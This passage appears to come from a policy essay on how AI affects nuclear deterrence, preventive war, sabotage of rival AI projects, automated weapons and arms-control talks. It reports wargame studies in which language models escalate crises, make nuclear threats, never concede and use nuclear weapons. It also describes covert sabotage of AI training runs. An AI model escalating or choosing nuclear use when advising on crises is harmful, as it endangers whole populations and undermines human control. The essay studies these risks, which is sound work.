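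Approximate answers, which often suffice on a battlefield, are less useful here because missing a single submarine defeats the purpose of the strike. But a computationally hard problem is not necessarily hard in every real case. Submarines have physical limits on speed and depth, and good software can discard most of the possible matches without checking them. Winter-Levy considers the problems very hard but hesitates to call them impossible, which seems the better-supported position.

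Geist's argument about deception is stronger. AI can make decoys behave like real weapons, insert false images into satellite feeds and overwhelm analysts with fake signals. If decoys cut the chance of recognising each of ten submarines from 99 to 90 per cent, the chance of finding all ten falls from 90 to 35 per cent, even though the attacker's sensors still work.

Geist writes, in a passage quoted by the Modern War Institute, that a world full of deception "appears incompatible with strategic stability as Westerners have typically conceived of it", though the consequences are far from obvious. Uncertainty could discourage an attack, but it could also lead governments to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

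Fearon allows that defences such as separating computers from networks would be useless if AI could control the minds of generals or leaders. Fearon considers this fanciful and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

### When there is no time to respond

Countermeasures work only if the defender has time to put them in place. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Suppose a state needs three years to deploy a new tracking method and its rival needs two years to counter it. The rival can be ready in time if it notices within the first year. If AI cuts deployment time to six months, the rival is exposed for 18 months even if it notices immediately.

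Fearon's case is weakest on this point, and he acknowledges that delays could matter. The Soviet Union eventually made its submarines quieter and changed how it used them, but only after the American advantage had lasted for years. The next such advantage could be briefer but more dangerous if it were larger.

The threat to deterrence depends heavily on whether rivals can see the new capability. A rival would see thousands of satellites going into orbit and could respond while the fleet was still growing, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected. Such a breakthrough could arrive suddenly, but it could only exploit signals that existing sensors pick up. The most sudden improvements are therefore likely to threaten mobile launchers more than submarines, because satellites already photograph roads but can see little beneath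 the sea.

The attacker would also face delays, because it would have to test the system, rewrite its war plans and persuade a leader to stake the country on software that had never been used for this purpose. Lalwani asks whether a president told that AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty would believe it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as aggressors. A future leader might judge differently, especially if the country's advantage seemed about to end.

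Defenders can narrow the window without waiting for a breakthrough. Keeping more submarines at sea, building decoys and varying the movements of their launchers would cost much less than replacing their arsenals. Sending seven more submarines to sea would cut the attacker's odds in the table above from 86 to 60 per cent. Few countries have that many to spare, and higher alert levels wear out crews and equipment, but even one or two more submarines would help.

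Other responses protect the deterrent but make accidents more likely, so a state could keep its second-strike capability and still be less safe than before. Crews might drive launchers faster, and governments might authorize junior officers to fire or might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone stops them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts that states will also build larger arsenals.

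### Wider access to weapons of mass destruction

Fearon concludes that AI's greater danger is giving individuals and small groups access to biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. Governments can repair a weakened deterrent against one another, but the threat of retaliation does little to restrain such people. Fearon writes that if everyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

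Fearon calls this ranking a guess. Developments since September 2025 mostly support the ranking, because OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their best models as possibly able to help people with limited training make known biological or chemical weapons, while no state has the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. But in the laboratory trials, AI helped novices much less with physical work than with problems on paper, which is a reason for caution. Fearon also notes that terrorists would still have to manufacture and deliver many of these agents in quantity.

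The comparison changes if it counts the harm from each event as well as its probability. If AI raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 500,000 expected deaths a year. An engineered pandemic that would kill 50 million would have to become 1 percentage point more likely each year to add as many. Nobody knows the real figures, so a small probability alone doesn't justify ranking the nuclear danger second.

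Fearon's ranking seems most convincing for the next few years, when making a dangerous pathogen requires far less new equipment than a disarming strike. It is less convincing for the 2030s if one state gains a large and sudden lead in AI. Fearon hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to keep AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from small groups, as Washington and Moscow once cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Cooperation would be harder if each suspected the other of using AI to search for its submarines.

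## Preventive, pre-emptive and accidental war

A state could go to war because it expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, even if no rival could take it away. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects a rival to grow stronger, so it can choose when to attack. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was a preventive attack. In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it believes a rival is about to attack, so it may have only days or minutes to act. Israel gave this reason for destroying most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack. An accidental war begins through a malfunction or misunderstanding, without any government choosing it.

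Faster research can shift power quickly, which gives a declining state a reason to fight before it grows weaker. New weapons and sensors can make a state doubt that its forces would survive a surprise attack, which gives it a reason to fire first. Machines that react within seconds can turn a mistake into a battle before anyone intervenes.

### Why a declining state might fight early

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so in principle there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide how strong they are and how much they care about the dispute. Another is the commitment problem, in which a settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have the strength and the motive to break. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment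 Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to large and rapid shifts in power.

In a simple model, a weakening state and a rising state both want a region worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight, the winner takes the region for both years, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. The weakening state has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, so its expected value from war is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3.

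To avoid this war, the rising state can give up the whole region this year, which is worth 1. Next year it will concede only as much as the weakening state could then gain by fighting. If the weakening state's chance of winning drops by 0.1, to 0.6, fighting next year would be worth 0.5 after subtracting the 0.1 cost of war. The rising state can therefore offer 1.5 in total, which is more than the 1.3 the weakening state would gain by attacking now, so it accepts. If its chance drops by 0.4, to 0.3, fighting next year would be worth only 0.2. The rising state can then offer at most 1.2, and the weakening state does better by attacking now. War becomes the better choice when the drop exceeds 0.3.

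This war leaves the two states with 1.8 to share instead of 2. The weakening state expects 1.3 and the rising state 0.5, so both would prefer a deal that gave them 1.4 and 0.6. But under that deal the rising state would have to hand over 0.4 next year, when it could get away with handing over only 0.2, and nobody could make it keep its promise.

The example assumes that both states know the odds and the costs, value next year as much as this year, and can't change how fast power shifts. It also assumes that the rising state sets next year's terms. If the weakening state could set them, it could demand 0.4, because the rising state would rather concede that than fight. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the weakening state, and there would be no war.

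Higher costs do not prevent the war until they become quite large. If war cost each side 0.2, the weakening state would get 1.2 by attacking and at most 1.1 from peace, so it would still attack. But it can always get at least 1 from peace, which is this year's share. Once war costs each side 0.4 or more, attacking gets it no more than 1, so it gains nothing by attacking, however far its power is about to fall.

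Preventive war between nuclear powers looks irrational in this model because the harm from a nuclear war would far outweigh the value of almost any disputed region. War could still seem worthwhile to a state that believed it could limit the harm by sabotaging its rival or destroying the rival's weapons, or to one that believed its survival was at stake.

### Preventive war over AI

In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight before Russia finished strengthening its army and railways, which they expected by about 1917. AI could shift power much faster. If AI systems began to improve their successors quickly, a lead of a few months could become a large military advantage, and the lagging state might have less than a year in which fighting still made sense. The rising state would then have to offer enough compensation all at once, rather than in stages as it could during a slower decline.

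Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would act this way. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, remains theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China doing that to stop apparently harmless research, citing a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

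But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk over AI if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A government that would never bomb a data centre to stop a research project might be much more willing to bomb one during a war over Taiwan.

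AI also makes it harder for governments to agree on who is stronger. Inspectors can count missiles, but tests of AI ability are imprecise, and a lead may exist only in secret software. Two governments could therefore each expect to win a war. This is Fearon's problem of hidden strength, which can cause a war even when power is not shifting.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project has options short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that these options already deter any state from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other.

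They argue that other states would feel threatened by the leading project because its owner could dominate them if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if its owner lost control of the AI. They conclude that rivals would disable such a project before it was finished, and that a government that expected this would not attempt one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with its data or make its chips fail more often, and the developers might mistake the damage for bad luck, since large training runs are unpredictable. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

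They consider protecting data centres impractical. No current defence can reliably protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

In the example of the two states, sabotage could shrink the weakening state's drop from 0.4 to 0.1 without a war, but only if the victim accepts the damage without fighting back. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) splits the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

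| Premise | Estimate | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China could not trust American promises of restraint | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up |
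| The United States backs down | 60% | Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may think that giving in looks weak |

Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow AI development in this way. Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), not given in the essay, that China commits serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. By these estimates, sabotage would lead to a confrontation two-thirds as often as it would work. The percentages are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney had earlier co-written an essay arguing that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

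The second premise depends on the commitment problem. Washington could promise today not to use superintelligence against the Chinese government, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once no other country could match its power. Delaney considers whether Washington could train its AI systems to refuse to overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement system without that rule. The idea is ingenious, but Beijing would have to be able to verify the training, and Washington may not want to bind itself so firmly.

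Another objection is that AI development has no clear line to cross. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but a developer could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never provoke a response. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably fly closer if it knew NATO would never do so. Attacks that start small could also show the leading state where its rival's limits are.

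This reply works only for attacks that the victim recognises. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state to know that its rivals are ready to sabotage it, but they also recommend methods that leave few traces. A hidden attack may slow a project, but if the damage looks like a faulty chip, the project's owner won't learn that a rival caused it. Visible attacks do warn rivals, but they are also the most likely to provoke retaliation.

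Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich far more uranium. Repeated attacks might cause a longer delay, but each one would add to the risk of provoking a war.

To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a project follows the rules. They advise against fortifying data centres, since even a rumour of it could alarm a rival. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more open to protection, which he lists alongside reassurance, such as sharing technology, and threats of retaliation. Protection is safest once complete, but it gives a rival a reason to attack while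 it is being built. Sharing technology directly reduces the rival's loss of power, though few leaders would want to give away their advantage.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that governments should worry less about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about the years before it arrives. Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Until it exists, governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, and they may assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

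Kreps concludes that faster progress could be safer if it were open enough for others to follow, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. AGI could then simulate how each side would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and rivals that ran similar simulations might misunderstand each other less. They would need to agree on formats and input assumptions, but would not have to share their software.

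The argument assumes that governments can see test results and the size of training runs. Kreps admits this is a lot to ask, because a state may be worse off if it discloses its progress and its rival does not. Kreps suggests monitoring chips and electricity use, which are harder to hide than software.

Clearer information would help with only one of Fearon's two problems. In the example of the two states, neither is uncertain about anything, and the weakening state attacks anyway. Better forecasts might even encourage that state to attack by removing any hope that its decline would be mild. Faster progress would make this worse if one state pulled ahead, because power would shift further in the time that governments need to negotiate.

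Kreps's argument also seems to depend mostly on openness, and a slow, open approach would reduce misunderstanding too. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would be a long time to live with uncertainty. AI has advanced so quickly since then that AGI may arrive much sooner, whether or not anyone tries to speed it up.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because developers cut corners when they race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers once had months to examine some new models, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. Kreps's argument is strongest if two rivals advance at nearly the same pace, because neither then gains enough of a lead to frighten the other.

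### Striking first out of fear

A government in a crisis must compare the risk of waiting with the certain cost of attacking. Suppose that being struck first would cost it 100, and that striking first would cost it *F*, the damage from whatever weapons the enemy had left. If *q* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting costs 100 × *q* on average. Striking first looks better when

*q > F ÷ 100*

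If the government expects most enemy weapons to survive its attack, *F* might be 95, and it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the enemy was about to attack. If it believes that a first strike would destroy nearly all of them, *F* might be 20, and being 21 per cent sure would be enough. The enemy can do the same calculation. Once it realises how little suspicion would trigger an attack, it has more reason to strike first.

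The government acts on its belief about *F*, so the belief matters even if it is wrong. It is doubtful that a disarming strike could succeed, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of one could still make states quick to attack.

A government also has less time to decide if it fears losing its weapons. If it trusts its submarines to survive, it can confirm a reported attack and then take hours or days to decide what to do. A government that expects to lose its missiles has to launch them on warning, within half an hour at most, and if the report was false, that launch starts the war.

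Warning systems sometimes report attacks that aren't happening. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed.

The same alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm from the same equipment has about a 50 per cent chance of being real. A government that would strike if it thought an attack 20 per cent likely would strike after the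 crisis alarm but not the ordinary one. A government that needed to be 95 per cent sure would wait in both cases.

Better warning systems would help, and AI might provide them. If it cut false alarms to one every 100,000 days, an alarm during the same crisis would have a 99 per cent chance of being real. But engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test such a system on, so they could not be sure it met this standard.

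Cheap conventional weapons can create the same fear. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and most of its warheads were not assigned to bombers. A similar attack would be much more frightening to a country with a small arsenal kept in a few places. That country could protect itself against surprise by keeping its weapons ready to launch at all times, but this would leave less time for someone to recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

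### Flash wars

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to set the price of the same biology book. One program priced its copy about 27 per cent above the other seller's, and the other priced its copy just below the first. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, but they kept reacting to each other until the book was priced at almost $24 million.

A flash war would be a battle that escalates because automated weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes before they mostly recovered.

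Suppose two countries guard a border with automated weapons, and each side answers any attack within two seconds, using 20 per cent more force than the attack it is answering. A single warning shot would lead to 30 replies within a minute, and the last would be about 240 times as strong as the first shot (1.2^30). If each reply were instead 10 per cent weaker than the attack before it, the thirtieth would be only about 4 per cent as strong as the first shot. A small difference in the rules therefore decides whether the incident grows or dies out. Engineers cannot test the two systems together because each side keeps its rules secret.

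The same rules would be safer if people carried them out, because people are slower. If each reply took an hour, 30 replies would take more than a day, and the two governments would have time to telephone each other. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can halt a war. Each country could still program its own weapons to respond with less force than the attacker used, or to wait for an officer's approval after the first reply.

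*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) would mostly class this as inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side acts on purpose but the other reads the action as more hostile than it was. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction. More reliable machines would reduce malfunctions but not misreadings. Zatsepina also warns that states understand deterrence differently. Russian doctrine emphasises coercive threats and early escalation, so a system built on Western assumptions might misread a Russian signal.

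An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Russian drones entered Poland in 2025, but neither incident started a war. In both cases people took hours or days to decide how to respond, and automated weapons would remove that delay. Still, a flash war would require both sides to let machines escalate without human approval, and the weapons would soon run short of ammunition or targets within range. The greater danger is probably that a border battle would leave leaders frightened and badly informed while they still had nuclear weapons in reserve.

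Human approval is a weak safeguard when the data are wrong, as they were at Minab. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that bad data or a hacked system could also lead to unintended escalation. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), however, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when many civilians might die, and trusted it more when it explained its reasons. Such distrust helps when a warning is false, as Petrov's was, but would be dangerous if the warning were real.

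### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment. In each simulation, eight countries run by the same model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The researchers ran five models, all now long out of date, ten times in each of three scenarios.

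All five models escalated to some degree, even when the game began without a conflict, and they kept building up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the results may depend on how they worded the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) later found that two simple changes to the settings reduced escalation in a similar game.

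Newer models used nuclear weapons much more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

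King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) drew attention to the threats, but the paper also reports nuclear use. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and both did in 95 per cent. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were also used in 95 per cent of games. The figure for use may be somewhat too high, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so a model that only made the threat would seem to count as having used one.

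No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed off only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but a random accident that Payne had built into the game replaced it with a more extreme one. Only the player who suffered such an accident knew that it was unintended.

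Deadlines made the largest difference. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. This fits the fear that shorter decision times are dangerous, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

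In every game about rising and declining powers, the models reasoned that they should act before their chance passed. This is weak evidence that they favour preventive war, because the instructions said the opportunity might not come again.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. In their first two games, models playing rival nuclear states avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. Unlike Payne, they let the models write their own moves rather than choose from a list, and they set no goals in the first two games. Either difference could explain why those two games avoided war. Three games are too few to tell, but they raise the possibility that the rules cause much of the escalation.

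Models also sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model that has read a great deal of Cold War strategy might similarly make nuclear threats because they are common in what it read. More games with the same model would measure this tendency more precisely but would not show whether the threats were a sensible response to the crisis.

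These experiments can reveal whether a particular model tends to escalate under particular rules, and which rule changes reduce that tendency. This is useful to know before an army takes the model's advice. Payne's result for GPT-5.2 is a good reason to test under time pressure. The experiments can't show how likely a real nuclear war is, partly because there has never been one between nuclear powers to compare the results with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites other military simulations in which models responded more aggressively than people, but people in simulations don't face the consequences of a real war either.

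Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to advise officials, so experiments with people would be more relevant. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes one from early 2023, in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security handled a crisis with a rival power. The organisers varied how much the players knew about the rival's use of AI. A further experiment could give only some players an AI adviser and compare the two groups' decisions under a deadline.

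### Automated nuclear threats

Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider whether a state could make its threats believable by handing the decision to a machine. In their example, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and then threatens to use nuclear weapons if other members come to Estonia's aid.

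Suppose a NATO government thinks a nuclear attack on itself would be 50 times as bad as losing Estonia. It should help Estonia if it thinks the chance that doing so would provoke such an attack is below 2 per cent. It might reasonably put the chance at 1 per cent if a Russian president would have to give the order and face retaliation. If it believed that a computer would launch automatically, it might put the chance at 50 per cent and stay out.

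Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of Parliament and the general public about a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack on countries that intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Answering a survey is much easier than abandoning an ally, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and a government that wants to win territory without a nuclear war could be tempted to automate its threats.

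The nearest precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, but it was meant to guarantee retaliation, and an officer still made the final decision. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. A machine that enforced a conquest would be more dangerous, because it would fire in response to a conventional war that the other side might consider purely defensive.

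The threat also has a weakness that engineering could not remove. If Russia's president could switch the machine off, NATO could expect the president to do so rather than die, and the threat would be no more credible than before. Without an off switch, Russia's survival would depend on software. NATO could not inspect the code, and Moscow would have strong reason to lie about it. Secret software would also make it hard to check the promises some nuclear powers have made to keep people in charge of launches.

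The machine would also need a rule for what counted as intervention. NATO could send money, then volunteers, then a few aircraft, and the programmers might not have thought through how the rule applied to each step. Even a well-designed system could fire by mistake. If the chance of that were 1 in 200 each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 years would be about 10 per cent. If NATO automated its retaliation as well, nobody on either side could stop the exchange that followed.

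## Treaties, rules and the time they need

Inspectors could check a ban on automated nuclear launch only by reading another state's most secret code. Other weapons rules are easier to check but take years to negotiate. Governments also give up a weapon more readily before their armies depend on it. A useful test of any measure is therefore whether it could work before the weapon it addresses arrives. The table shows how long some agreements took.

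| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | The weapon when governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | Too weak to protect a country |
| Ban on blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 1998 | Barely in use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1992 | 1997 | In use since 1915 |
| Ban on anti-personnel landmines | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | In use for decades |
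| New START (nuclear limits) | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Large arsenals for decades |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Due by 2028 | Unknown | Already in use |

New START took only a year to negotiate because American and Russian officials could reuse definitions and inspection methods from an earlier treaty, which had taken nine years. Supporters of the landmine ban left a forum where any state could block them and negotiated their own treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best precedent of the three because Washington and Moscow gave up nationwide missile defences when neither could build a good one, and the limits held until the United States withdrew in 2002.

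### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts needlessly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years before governments set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* describes how Russia held up the 2023 annual meeting for more than a day by blocking its rules of procedure. The experts were then given a mandate to consider what an agreement might contain, but not to negotiate one.

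The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, and gave the experts two five-day sessions for 2026. Even if they had met for ten days in each of the 13 years, that would total only 130 days, or about six months of ordinary work. The process was slow mainly because meetings were rare and some governments did not want an agreement.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations record. At the conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a rule book. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The countries reached a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. It gives the experts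 two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). If they keep to ten days of meetings a year, they will have 20 days for this work.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in October 163 states there backed a call to negotiate a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) presents the Assembly as a more inclusive forum. Supporters could probably finish a treaty there much sooner, but the states that build the most autonomous weapons would probably stay out, as they did with the landmine ban. Members can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In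 2025 five of Russia's neighbours began withdrawing from the landmine ban.

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that early action works. Armies lost little by accepting that ban, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomous weapons are far more useful than blinding lasers, and some are already in service, so a general ban would come too late. The ICRC wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. No large swarm that hunts people exists yet, so states could still ban such swarms in advance.

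### What the biological and chemical conventions can check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war. The convention allows work on vaccines and protective equipment, so an illegal programme can look much like a legal one.

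The biological convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Governments are supposed to file yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the declarations. The OPCW (2020) notes in a history of the chemical ban that negotiators finished the biological treaty fairly quickly but without any way to verify compliance. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

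Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda in 2022. Their working group holds its last session on 7–11 December 2026 and reports to a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the observer Richard Guthrie reports that most of the draft was close to agreement in August. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that month that the whole process could implode without a deal. A deal would still not create inspectors, because the draft's passages on verification mainly list possible topics for later discussion. If talks on inspections began in 2027 and took 12 years, as the last stage of the chemical weapons talks did, the text would be ready in 2039.

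The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use and possession of chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy their stocks. OPCW inspectors visit military sites and chemical factories. Any member can also demand an inspection of another at short notice, though none ever has. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists the OPCW's budget as €80.5 million, roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft.

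Chemical weapons went on the agenda of the disarmament talks in Geneva in August 1968, and diplomats set up a working group in March 1980, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, says the negotiations took 12 years and produced a text in September 1992. Britain's FCDO (2022) partly credits the end of the Cold War for the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, after four years spent setting up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023, 55 years after chemical weapons went on the Geneva agenda.

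The bans on biological and chemical weapons already cover any germ or poison made for war, including those AI has yet to design. But governments lack a way to catch violators, especially in biology.

President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the partisan newsletter Malone News, describes hypothetical software that searches genetic databases, equipment purchases and flows of money for signs of a secret programme. Such software could find leads sooner than analysts can, but a lead does not show what a laboratory's work is for. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), the policy analyst James Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed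 to link it to weapons. An inspection could have settled the question without an attack, but the convention gives nobody the right to carry one out.

### Nuclear limits and human control

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspectors stopped visiting in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty limit or agreed inspections. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Such a promise can slow an arms race, but either side can drop it without notice.

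There is still time to prevent arsenals many times larger than today's, because building them would take years of industrial growth. Smaller increases could come sooner. The United States and Russia both have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they can hold, and they could add hundreds from storage within a few years. Their negotiators could build on earlier treaties, but China has never accepted limits on its growing arsenal.

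The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024, but Russia did not join them. Governments can make such a pledge in a single meeting, so they can easily do it before the weapon exists, but outsiders cannot check whether they keep it. The pledge also does not limit how much AI may shape the decision. A president with eight minutes to respond to a warning from software, choosing among options that software had ranked, would still formally be in control.

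### Counting chips and checking software

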